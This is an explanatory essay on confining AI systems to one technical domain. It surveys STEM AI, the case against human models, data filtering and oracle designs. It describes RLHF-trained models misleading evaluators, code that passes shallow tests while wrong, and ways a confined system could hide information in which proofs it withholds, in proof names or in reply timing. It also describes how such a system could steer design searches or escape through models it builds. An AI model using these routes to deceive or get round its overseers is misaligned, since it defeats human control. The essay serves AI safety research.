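# Confining an AI system to one task domain when its effects reach the wider world

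## The proposal to keep an AI system inside one technical domain

Some AI safety researchers have proposed confining advanced AI systems to a single technical domain, such as proofs in a formal language or the structure of crystals. Each system would solve problems in its domain and would never need to understand the people who read its answers. The researchers hope that a system without this understanding would be much worse at deceiving people, and that people could check its work with more confidence.

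In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the general case for building AI without any representation of human beings. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) described a specific design of this kind and named it STEM AI. Both papers concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work, but much of the reasoning also applies to weaker systems.

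### Human models and the case against them

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, behave, judge or prefer. Safety researchers often include such models deliberately, because what people want is hard to write down and the system can instead learn it from what they say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a program that predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguish people's actual preferences, what they would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as asking somebody with limited time whether a plan looks good. A human model captures the evaluation procedure, so a system that optimises hard against it will tend to find plans that look good but aren't.

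To show why confinement to one domain matters, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure that it is safe, so they run it in isolation on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and examine the results. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the city should now build one depends on what the AGI knew. If it knew about transport and nothing about reviewers, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. But if it also had a model of what reviewers approve, the design may look good because the AGI tailored it to win their approval.

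If all good designs pass review, the chance that a design which passed is good is g / (g + (1 − g)f), where g is the share of designs that are good and f is the share of bad designs that pass. With half the designs good and f at 10%, that chance is 91%. If f rises to 50%, it drops to 67%, even though the reviewers have done nothing differently. The worry about human models is that they could raise f. Kumar and Garrabrant call what the city wants an independent audit. They compare losing it to teaching to the test, where a student who has studied past papers gets a score that is a less reliable measure of how well they know the material.

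In a small experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a language model's wrong answers. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people would approve, usually using an automated substitute for human judges. The researchers trained two small models with RLHF, one on reading-comprehension questions and one on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to judge correctness. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong reading answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward imitated judgements of that specific kind of answer. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

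The programming half complicates the argument, though. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. That reward held no theory of anybody's mind, only an imitation of a habit, and the model still learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. Fitting an audit can take very little that one would want to call a model of a person. (Kumar and Garrabrant concede a related leak: developers who keep rejecting and rebuilding a designer also select for designs that fool them, if more weakly.)

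Their other main reason is the risk of manipulation. A system that understands the mistakes people make can more easily hide its activity from overseers, break into a secured computer or talk someone into a bad decision. Human modelling, they write, is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that models people accurately is similar in design to one that uses the model against them. A bug makes the finished system slightly different from the intended one, so similar designs ought to be harmless too. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which makes a system minimise what it should have maximised. This error would do less harm in an objective about puzzles than in one about human preferences.

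Garrabrant has since put more emphasis on inspection in this argument. He thinks overseers might, with years of work, learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. He has almost no hope that they could distinguish honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. If all human modelling were banned, inspectors would at least have some chance of detecting violations.

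The best current evidence on persuasion suggests that manipulation may depend partly on factors other than psychological insight, such as the length and speed of replies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue UK policy questions in text chats. The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. But the AI systems also replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching was 0.0 points.

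So the advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. This suggests that a confined system with a great many facts about its own subject, and room to set them out, might keep more persuasive power than the proposal assumes. The study does not show that it is safe for an AI to model people, however, because the slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and the study did not test a system that lacked a model of its listener.

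### STEM AI

In Hubinger's version, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They then use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network computes internally, to check that none of the model's computation is about anything outside its sandbox. He motivates this with Kumar and Garrabrant's argument that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be far less able to trick anyone.

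Hubinger does not claim that the design guarantees safety. He expects that, in the limit, the best STEM problem-solvers would have goals that conflict with people's, whatever subject they work on. He also points out that a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create another model that reasons about the world outside it. The design appeals to him because he thinks solutions to purely STEM problems, in which he includes protein folding and nanotechnology, could cure major illnesses and be worth more than anything other forms of advanced AI would deliver.

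One drawback he takes seriously is that a STEM AI could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because that work requires thinking about people. Even without leaving its domain, the system might therefore do harm, because its inventions could make powerful AI much easier to build but no more likely to be safe.

### A theorem prover and a materials designer

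One example of such a system is a theorem prover, which takes a mathematical statement in a formal language, often Lean, and looks for a proof. A person first translates the claim into Lean, defining every object and writing out every assumption. If the prover produces a proof, a small program called a proof checker mechanically accepts or rejects it.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple present-day example. A general-purpose language model proposes a proof, and Lean's compiler tests it and returns any error messages. If the proof compiles, a second language model checks that the proposer hasn't altered the theorem or used a programming trick to get incomplete work accepted. After a failure, the proposer makes notes for itself and tries again.

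The materials designer takes a list of physical properties, for instance those of a solid that conducts lithium ions well and stays stable in air, and proposes a chemical composition and a crystal structure. Simulations can weed out poor candidates, but the designer has no equivalent of the proof checker, so somebody has to make the substance and measure it. A laboratory must decide whether to spend money on a proposal before anyone knows if it is right, so this system depends much more on human judgement than the prover does.

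### Whether a confined system would be worth having

Kumar and Garrabrant ask, but do not answer, how their own proposal would lead to a better future even once someone has solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing (building objects to order, atom by atom). Giving everyone access to a superintelligent tool that does not encode their values "does not obviously produce a future where those values are realised", and giving it to a few people is no more promising. Without a model of humans to supply the aim, people have to turn each thing they want into a well-specified technical task, alone or with the help of systems that contain equally little information about people.

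Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, does not dispute the reasoning about danger but rejects the conclusion, mainly because he thinks that avoiding human models would reduce performance too much. He measures what a system knows about human wishes in bits. People want very few of the behaviours a system could have, and each bit of information about what they want halves the candidates. If there were 1,024 possible behaviours, ten bits would pick out one. A general instruction worth two bits, perhaps "prefer plans with little impact", would leave 256. He argues that the most useful systems will be the ones that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, and that such a system will understand people well even if nobody meant to put a human model in it. Restricting this information would therefore limit how useful a system could be.

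Developers could accept the limit on usefulness if nobody built the more useful kind of system first. That would take either strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of all the others, and Shah thinks the second is particularly unlikely. He does favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, so the disagreement is more about whether research on AI without human models is worth pursuing than about which tasks are safer.

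The bit-counting argument is weakest for formal mathematics. A theorem stated in Lean already specifies what counts as success, so the prover needs no further information about what anyone wants in order to prove it correctly. Shah allows that tools with formal specifications may be an exception, though he expects their usefulness to reach a limit too. But information about human wishes still came in earlier, when a mathematician decided which theorem was worth proving.

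General-purpose models, which are exposed to a wide range of human writing, can also outperform specialist models at the specialists' own task. Lean users mark a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry". In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 1,000 of these gaps from a January 2026 snapshot of real projects. With 32 attempts at each gap, Google's general-purpose Gemini Pro 3 filled 20.5% of them. Kimina Prover, which was trained specifically for Lean, filled 7.7%. An agent built on a general model performed best overall, although the different approaches solved partly different problems. Requena and colleagues likewise report that Lean-specific training was once often necessary, but that general models have made significant progress toward removing that need.

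This supports Shah less than it seems to. The Kimina model in the test is small, at 8 billion parameters, and Letson and colleagues caution that some provers expect whole theorems, so filling isolated gaps is slightly unfamiliar work. More importantly, Kimina's developers started from a general-purpose language model and trained it further, so it is not an example of a system built without knowledge of people. The only systems tested that clearly fit that description were Lean's built-in tactics, which are fixed routines that involve no learning. They filled 8.4% of the gaps, a little more than Kimina did. Nobody in this comparison tested a strong model trained on mathematics alone. The results do show that a developer who wants a good prover now has good reason to start from a model trained on a large amount of human writing.

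### What the boundary has to let through

Even without the performance problem, confinement would face another difficulty, because the system's work is useful only when it has effects outside the machine. A proof becomes useful when mathematicians build on it or an engineer relies on it to certify a braking system, and a new electrolyte becomes useful when a factory puts it into batteries. These are downstream effects, changes in the world that the system's output or operation causes, directly or indirectly. They are the reason for building the system, so a boundary that stopped all of them would also stop the benefit.

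A workable boundary therefore has to allow some effects on the outside world and block others, and a task's subject matter is a poor guide to which are which. A faster method for factoring large numbers is pure mathematics, but it could also expose encrypted messages. Separating wanted effects from unwanted ones seems to require some knowledge of what people want, which the proposal was designed to leave out. If the rule can't be written without referring to people, someone has to choose which effects it covers, and it is far from clear who that should be.

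It helps to be specific about what the rule limits, because "staying in the domain" can mean at least five things:

- What the system knows. Developers might train the prover on formal mathematics only, and the materials designer on chemistry and physics. STEM AI is mostly a limit of this kind.
- What it outputs. The prover may return a Lean proof and nothing else. The designer may return a formula and a set of atomic coordinates, with no accompanying essay on why the laboratory should be excited.
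- What it has an incentive to influence. If training rewards only the proof checker's acceptance, the prover gains nothing by changing a mathematician's mind, even if it could.
- What its operators authorise it to do. They might permit certain files, one computing cluster and a simulation package, and rule out ordering chemicals.
- What it changes. Here the rule applies to the effects themselves, wherever they arise, for example through an impact measure, a formula that penalises a system for altering the world.

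A system can stay within one of these limits but not another. The prover that Requena and colleagues built works on a highly abstract subject and returns Lean code, which a compiler checks, but they also let it search the web.

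## Limiting what the system knows

A limit on knowledge takes effect before anyone gives the system a task. If the materials designer never learned how a laboratory director decides what to fund, nobody has to stop it from exploiting that knowledge. Developers could try to keep subjects apart while the system reasons, erase unwanted information from a neural network as it trains, or remove the relevant text from the training data. The best experimental evidence is about removing text, but the difficulty is easier to see in the other two approaches.

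### Ruling things in and ruling things out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, stated the idea very directly in a piece of fiction. In the story, an invented civilisation has worked out how to build a limited AI in case it ever needs to build one in a hurry. One of its design principles, "domaining", is that the AI should figure out only what it needs to know for its task and, as far as possible, think about separate subjects separately. While it works out how to build part of a molecular machine, for example, it should not also be reasoning about its operators. Yudkowsky thinks a lot of the threats come from reasoning that crosses between domains.

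A related principle in the story is whitelisting, which means that every boundary should list what is allowed and keep out everything else. A whitelist for the theorem prover might contain the Lean language and a library of formal proofs. A blacklist would instead list what is forbidden, which might include psychology, politics and the names of the staff. An omission from a whitelist is more likely to be noticed, because some proofs will fail and somebody will probably ask why, whereas the system may learn a subject missing from a blacklist without anybody noticing.

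That makes whitelisting safer, but whoever writes the whitelist still has to know what the allowed domain contains, which can be more than its name suggests. Mathematics includes game theory and decision theory, which are about agents making choices, so a whitelist with the single entry "mathematics" would allow reasoning about agents. When Garrabrant and Shah debated human models in public, a listener pointed out that a system versed in these subjects might attack whoever runs its sandbox after inferring only that some agent is there, without knowing that the agent is human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general "already scary", though less so than reasoning about people, and Shah thought that anyone who takes this approach should probably exclude it.

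Yudkowsky's fictional engineers also believe that the AI should not model other minds, including human ones, in accurate detail, a principle they call behaviourism. They worry that a detailed model of a hostile mind could leak information into the rest of the system, and that the modelled mind might have experiences of its own. *Thoughts on Human Models* also raises the second worry, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of beings that exist only inside a computation.

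An engineer can't work out how to build the system from these principles alone. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, which aren't labeled to distinguish knowledge about chemistry from knowledge about chemists.

### Erasing knowledge during training

In a proposal from a MIRI workshop, developers attach a second network, called an adversary, to the one that does the task. The adversary looks at the main network's internal representations and tries to extract information from outside the domain, perhaps by predicting what one person will say next to another. The developers then train the main network to make this harder.

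Let T be the main network's loss on its task, where a loss is a measure of error, and let A be the adversary's loss on the outside question. The adversary learns to make A small. The main network learns to minimise

T − wA

where w is a weight that the developers choose. Because of the minus sign, the main network does better when the adversary does worse. In practice, the developers take the training signal that would help the adversary and reverse it before it reaches the main network, so that the network gradually loses whatever the adversary was using.

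Pushed to the end, this could destroy knowledge that the task needs. The proposal therefore stops the erasure at a baseline, a simple model of the outside world that the developers already consider safe. If B is the baseline model's loss on the same question, one way to write the new objective is

T − w × min(A, B).

Once the adversary does no better than the baseline, A is at least as large as B, and erasing more does not benefit the main network.

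For a yes-or-no question about people, a coin flip has a loss of 1 bit. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 0.9 bits, the adversary reaches 0.4 by reading the main network, and w is 0.5. Raising the adversary's loss to the baseline's improves the objective by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.25. So training will remove the knowledge the adversary is using if doing so adds less than 0.25 to the task loss, and will otherwise tend to leave at least some of it. The developers can raise w, but for any fixed w, knowledge that is useful enough for the task will remain.

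The workshop proposal suggests some test cases. A network might learn to play text-based adventure games without understanding human psychology any better than a basic language model does. Or it might do chemistry inside a sealed box while the adversary quizzes it about objects outside, including the hardware the network runs on.

The main objection, which several people raised when the proposal appeared, is that the adversary needs a very specific definition of "outside". If developers can name the things they don't want the network to predict, the method is fairly straightforward. But nobody in the discussion knew a good way to censor everything outside a domain. Without one, training will produce whatever network does best on the task while keeping outside knowledge where this particular adversary can't detect it. For example, an adversary that tests for knowledge of conversations could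 easily miss that a network has learned how referees score grant applications.

Another participant conceded that the method only makes outside knowledge less attractive to acquire, and that it would not hold for extremely capable systems. He expected a sandboxed network to have the strongest incentive to learn obvious facts about whatever is immediately outside the sandbox. This is a problem for confining an AI, because its hardware and operators are immediately outside.

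One commenter proposed a whitelisting version. The developers first build a censor that can suppress all of the network's knowledge, for instance by training the network until another network can't distinguish its output from random bits. They then prevent the censor from using any information about the permitted domain, so that the network keeps its knowledge of that domain. The developers therefore have to define only the permitted domain, which is much easier than defining everything outside it. But they still have to represent the domain with a dataset, and the commenter admitted that it may be hard to know in advance whether a given dataset implies too small or too large a domain.

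### Filtering the training data

Never showing the system the unwanted material may be simpler. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filter's first stage flagged any training document containing two or more key terms from a list, which another language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. In the second stage, a small classifier separated flagged documents that were really about those topics from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the main training set. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

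The researchers tested the models with questions on the same sort of biology. When the models couldn't compare answer options side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The effect was also fairly durable. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material even when trained on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps, by a margin more than ten times larger than earlier methods had achieved. Ordinary further training on encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it did in models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles how a finished model processes unwanted topics.

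Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Part of their motivation came from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which picked up some basic French even though it was trained on English documents with only the occasional French phrase. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either let such phrases through or delete a lot of harmless text.

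Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, using medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects. When they removed individual tokens from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with size across the models they trained, which is encouraging, although even the largest was tiny by current standards.

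These are good results for a limit on knowledge, but filtering out what a system could use to model humans is a different task. Both teams used a blacklist to remove one subject from a general collection of human writing. In O'Brien and colleagues' filter, about 92% of the main training documents contained too few listed terms to trigger a check, so they were included without further review. Knowledge of weapons biology is concentrated in relatively few documents, but almost everything people write contains some knowledge of people. For example, a mathematics textbook that warns readers about a common mistake also conveys something about how people think.

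O'Brien and colleagues noticed that when other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes less robust against misuse. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and fails for general propensities, which can emerge without any particular fact. Understanding people probably involves both. A filter might keep out the results of a psychology experiment, but a general sense of what sounds convincing would be much harder to remove.

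The filters that developers use can be even less ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary or sensitive personal data from the model's training text. Such a filter protects particular individuals, but a model can still learn from the remaining text how people in general think.

Even a perfect filter controls only what the model knows when training ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, cautions that a model can acquire missing capabilities through tools such as online search. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking resisted using the passages, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied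 passages.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can search for dangerous information, a human can too, so the model adds little. This is reasonable when the worry is that a person will misuse the model, but much less reassuring when the worry is that the model will manipulate its overseers, because being able to look up the same psychology does not protect them. The prover that Requena and colleagues built can search the web, so filtering its training data would not keep it ignorant of people for long.

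Filtering also leaves open what counts as unwanted. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of test questions as their target and openly set aside the problem of drawing the boundary. They expect any serious attempt to draw it to leave grey areas that someone can exploit.

### Traces of people in technical data

Kumar and Garrabrant think that training only on technical material would help, but that even abstract tasks leak some information about the people who set them. Their example is a collection of puzzles, which contains information about its designers, especially if they made the puzzles to represent human problems. Similarly, a library of formal proofs shows which theorems mathematicians thought worth proving, which names they found helpful and which steps they considered too obvious to write out. A system that studied the library closely could learn quite a lot about what mathematicians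 like, even though the library never describes a mathematician.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that technical-looking data can carry a trait without visibly referring to it. They had a language model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects would have found nothing in the numbers to remove.

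The effect depended on the two models having started from the same base model, which limits its relevance to confinement. If developers train a prover from scratch on formal proofs, a general language model that wrote some of those proofs probably can't pass on its habits this way. If they instead continue training a general model on proofs that another model from the same base wrote, the other model's habits might carry over. The experiments show that inspecting the content of training data is not enough to know what a model will learn from it. But a liking for owls is much simpler than a detailed understanding of people, and the experiments do not show that a list of numbers could pass on such an understanding.

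Some leakage is therefore close to certain, and the question is how much would matter. Garrabrant uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Ideally, the system's knowledge K would have little mutual information with facts about humans H. But this test is incomplete, because people and provers share harmless facts, such as that 7 is prime. A better quantity would be the mutual information that remains once the domain D and other background facts are given, usually written I(K; H | D). Garrabrant accepts that plain mutual information is too crude a test and thinks the right concept may not exist yet.

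### The task and the source of feedback

Information about people can reach the system through its training data and through the feedback developers have to give it on its performance. Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about how much this second route matters.

Shah proposed rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model humans. He claimed the rating depends mainly on what developers want the system to do, and much less on where its feedback comes from. A system for physics would score low even if people supervised its training, and one for marketing would score high however it was trained.

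Garrabrant was thinking of methods that involve people in training. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who answers questions with help from an earlier version of the model. In debate, two models argue and a human judges. Both methods appeal to safety researchers because people can supervise both the system's answers and how it reaches them. Garrabrant objects that supervising reasoning draws on much of what makes us human. A physics system trained this way would absorb much of that, even though its task has nothing to do with people.

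Shah largely accepted this point. He guessed that feedback on a physics system's reasoning might multiply its information about humans by ten, a number he said he had made up, while the same feedback might add 1% for a sales system. These guesses are compatible if feedback adds roughly the same amount of information to each system. Suppose the physics system gets 10 units of information about humans from its task alone, and the sales system gets 10,000. Adding 90 units to each would multiply the first total by ten and increase the second by about 1%.

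So the source of feedback matters most for the systems that developers might want to confine. The theorem prover has a big advantage because a proof checker can judge its results, so no person has to grade its reasoning. The materials designer can get some feedback from simulations, but it will start learning about chemists if they also rate its proposals for plausibility.

If developers remove this feedback and reward only results, the system has to discover its own way of reasoning, which Garrabrant and Shah agreed could be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant thinks this risk differs in kind from the risk of human models, and he isn't sure which is worse. He isn't satisfied with either approach, so he would like researchers to study both.

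Shah would still put his effort into human supervision. When he considers the whole plan, including what people would do with the finished system, he thinks amplification is more than a hundred times as likely to work. He accepts that a science system without human models may be the safer choice when it is only somewhat more capable than people, but he is much more worried about a vastly more capable one. If it had goals, more resources would probably help it reach them. This would give it a reason to study the outside world and the people there, and it might learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant did not really dispute this and said he would not want to rely on the approach forever.

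This exchange suggests treating a system's ignorance as temporary protection. The ignorance might last long enough for the developers to get some useful work out of the system. But if the system later begins to learn about them, they will have little reason to trust it, because they have never trained it to deal with people well.

### Models that build other models

Hubinger warns that even a system that stays ignorant itself could create a model that is not confined. The model could be part of the system's visible output. Suppose someone asks the prover for a better way to search for proofs, and it designs a learning program. The program is a mathematical object, so it is inside the domain. But when a user runs it on a collection of emails, it starts learning about people. The model could also form inside the system, because a large network may develop a part that runs its own search with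 its own objective. Safety researchers call such a part a mesa-optimiser. Checking that the outer model reasons only about mathematics does not establish what the inner one will do.

Hubinger says that every proposal he examined has some trouble extending its safety guarantees to the models a system creates, but he considers the problem especially severe for STEM AI. That design relies on keeping the model's attention inside the sandbox, and a model the system creates need not inherit that restriction.

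He thinks developers could either try to prevent any mesa-optimiser from forming, or allow them but make sure that each one is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by some fixed standard without considering the consequences. He hopes either condition would be easier to enforce in a system that does not model people, since modelling an agent may make a network more likely to become agent-like itself. Kumar and Garrabrant have a similar concern about systems that predict human preferences, although they think it adds only a little risk.

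Both of Hubinger's responses depend on tools that can find an optimiser inside a network and show what it is doing. This weakens one attraction of confinement, Garrabrant's hope that inspectors would only have to recognise whether a system is thinking about people. On Hubinger's account, they also have to recognise when the system is building something that could think about people.

### Where mathematics systems get their knowledge

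Current theorem provers give developers little experience with systems whose knowledge is limited in this way, because the strongest ones run on general-purpose language models and even Kimina, which specializes in Lean, began as one. Further training on proofs improves a model's mathematics, but there is no reason to think it erases what the model already learned about readers, arguments and mistakes.

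Shah thinks we should expect this, because it seems much easier to learn general reasoning from people than to rediscover it through something like evolution. But he accepts that narrow scientific systems can do without it, and gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Garrabrant's favourite example is Go, where programs became superhuman by playing against themselves. He thinks a system might learn mathematics in a similar way, perhaps by inventing concepts and testing how useful they are for further problems. Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest training in computer-generated virtual environments, because these would contain much less about people than human text and video do.

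There is a decent argument that such systems would stay ignorant of the outside world. A network trained only on chess gets no reward for thinking about anything else, so any capacity it spent on the outside world would be wasted. The same should hold for mathematics, as long as the problems have no connection to the real world or to the system itself. That condition is stricter than it looks, because a prover for engineers will handle statements about brakes and aircraft, and one that helps to improve AI systems may well handle statements about itself.

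If the results from small models carry over, developers might be able to keep knowledge of virology out of a strong prover, but keeping out knowledge of people would probably require a new kind of system.

### A system that knows nothing about people

If someone does build a system with such limited knowledge, it would be less able to deceive its overseers on purpose. It could still change their lives, because limiting what it knows does not limit what happens to its results.

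An AI system that designs materials might find that the best solid for carrying lithium ions contains thallium, which is highly poisonous. If the system's knowledge of thallium is limited to properties such as the atom's size and charge, it has no reason to reject the material. A chemist with the same knowledge of crystals would hesitate, because the chemist also knows that thallium dust poisons factory workers who breathe it. The developers could forbid thallium and every other element they know to be toxic, but if they left out a harmful compound, the system would lack the knowledge to notice the omission.

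## Limiting what the system can output

An AI that designs things without knowing thallium is poisonous is dangerous only because someone may act on its answer. Developers can therefore try to restrict what the system can output, whatever it knows. The best-known restriction is to build an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, on Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI alignment, is about how much further the restriction might have to go. Alice proposes tighter and tighter limits, and Bob looks for what each one still lets through.

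### From free answers to a single verdict

Alice starts with an oracle that can answer freely. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well the developers can give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to formalise. He also thinks this design gives up a lot of useful capability. An AI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect the world from other dangerous AIs, but an oracle could do this only by telling people how to build such a machine, and then they would have the dangerous machine anyway.

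Alice moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for its answers. This prevents the AI from acting physically, including doing any physical work that might have been useful to people. After Bob suggests that the AI could send signals through its hardware, Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about them. But someone still reads the answers, so the AI can manipulate the reader. Alice suggests not telling it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code.

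Alice then limits the answer to a few bits. Three bits can pick one of eight options, but they can't carry a persuasive essay. Bob points out that the AI could also signal through how long it takes to reply, so Alice controls the timing as well. These limits also rule out explanations, designs and any option that nobody thought to list. When Bob asks what anyone would do with so little, Alice proposes asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that an AI with bad goals could pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI later. The people asking couldn't check the answer, and one bit is enough to do enormous harm when the question matters this much.

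In the last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The proof goes into a verifier, which outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the verifier. The AI can no longer recommend a bad policy, because it can't make a false theorem pass. But people can't read the proof, so they learn that a theorem holds without learning why. Bob agrees that this complete system might work but says it is now useless.

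### Whether a single verdict is useful

Alice objects that people could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable, and that the system might take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. Bob answers that this would add a lot to human knowledge but wouldn't save the world. He gives the example of MIRI, where researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want because most of their work is thinking up theorems. If they had always had Alice's machine, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own research would be only perhaps a week or a month ahead.

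Bob is judging the machine by whether it could decisively protect the world from other AIs, which is a very demanding standard. Plenty of useful work doesn't meet it. An engineer who wants to certify a braking system already has the statement to be proved, that the controller always meets its specification, and may not want to read ten thousand lines of proof. A single reliable verdict would give that engineer most of what the system could offer.

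A later proposal is also meant to meet Bob's standard. People would write a formal specification of something powerful, such as a nanotechnology system, and use one-bit verdicts to find a design that satisfies it. One critic objected that a verdict of 1 would prove only that a design exists, and finding it might still be extremely hard. The reply was that people could extract the design one bit at a time. If a computer file can describe the design, they first ask whether there is a valid file that starts with 0, then, if so, whether there is one that starts with 00, and so on. A file of 10,000 bits takes roughly 10,000 questions, whereas trying every possible file would take 2^10,000 attempts.

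The useless machine can therefore deliver designs in principle, but to do so it must output a great many bits, and someone must formally specify what a safe and useful nanotechnology system is.

### Counting what gets out

Each verdict is one bit, so a hundred verdicts allow 2^100 patterns, about 1.3 × 10^30, enough to spell out a twelve-character message. With a sound checker, which never accepts an invalid proof, the system can't produce most of those patterns. If a theorem is false, the verdict is 0 whatever the system does. The system controls the verdict only when it can prove a true theorem, because it can then submit the proof or withhold it.

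Suppose the system can prove 60 of the hundred theorems. By choosing which of those proofs to submit, it can produce 2^60 different patterns, enough to convey 60 bits, even though every result it submits is true. The operators can reduce this to one bit by releasing nothing unless all hundred proofs pass. But in this example they would never release any proofs, because the system can't prove the other 40 theorems.

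Withholding is hard to detect because a 0 may also mean that the theorem is false, that the axioms don't settle it or that the proof was too hard to find. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves that better search cannot remove this ambiguity in general. If a program proposes candidate proofs, tests each with a checker and stops after a computable number of attempts, its "yes" is always right, but it answers "no" to infinitely many provable statements, however well it chooses candidates.

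Withholding also undermines the piece-by-piece method. Suppose about a trillion (2^40) designs satisfy the specification. The system can decline to prove that a valid file starts with 0, then prove that one starts with 1. By doing the same at later steps, it can lead the operators to any of the trillion designs. That gives it 40 bits of choice, the same as if it had handed over a valid design directly. One commenter on the Arbital page pointed out the general problem that an AI which sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

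The operators could refuse to move on to 1 until the system has proved that no valid file starts with 0. The system would then have to deliver the first valid design in numerical order or stop. But a proof that no such file exists can be impossibly long. To avoid this problem, the one-bit proposal replaces the proof checker with a verifier that asks the AI random questions and accepts only if the answers are consistent. This can confirm some claims whose written proofs would be far too long to check, with a tiny chance of error. The AI still has to be powerful enough to answer the verifier's questions.

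If people want to read the proof, much more information can get out. If a proof has 200 places where either of two steps would be valid, the system's choices can carry 200 bits, or 25 characters of ordinary text. The names inside the proof can carry more. A name of eight freely chosen letters holds about 38 bits, so a hundred names hold nearly 3,800. A simple program could replace the names with standard ones, but standardising the choice of intermediate results would be much harder, and those are what mathematicians most want to see.

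Letting the system choose the theorem again allows its output to carry more information. Late in the dialogue, Alice suggests that the AI could show researchers the outline of a framework for building AI and prove something about it. Bob worries that it would slip in a decision-theory trick that lets it take over. Even if every theorem were true, the system would have chosen what the researchers build on. Picking one theorem from a list of a million takes only about 20 bits, so the number of bits is a poor measure of how much harm an answer could do.

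### What a proof checker guarantees

When a proof checker accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms by the permitted rules. In Lean, a small part of the software called the kernel does this checking. Even if the much larger programs that help people write proofs have faults, the kernel should reject any invalid proof they produce. A checker is attractive for confining an AI because people can rely on the result without trusting the person or program that found the proof.

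They do have to trust the checker. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2020), which describes a deliberately simple checker, distinguishes faults in the logic from faults in the implementation. Mathematicians have long studied the standard axioms and widely trust them. It is much harder to be sure about the program that applies the axioms, the compiler that translated it, the operating system and the hardware.

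Even one theorem can require a reader to trust many things. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) is unusually open about this. Its proof relies on 25 checking programs that run outside Lean's kernel because the calculations are so large. A reader has to trust the kernel, Lean's compiler and interpreter, the axioms, two cited results that the proof assumes, and the formal statement of the main theorem. The checkers test all the data that other programs supplied, so the reader doesn't have to trust it.

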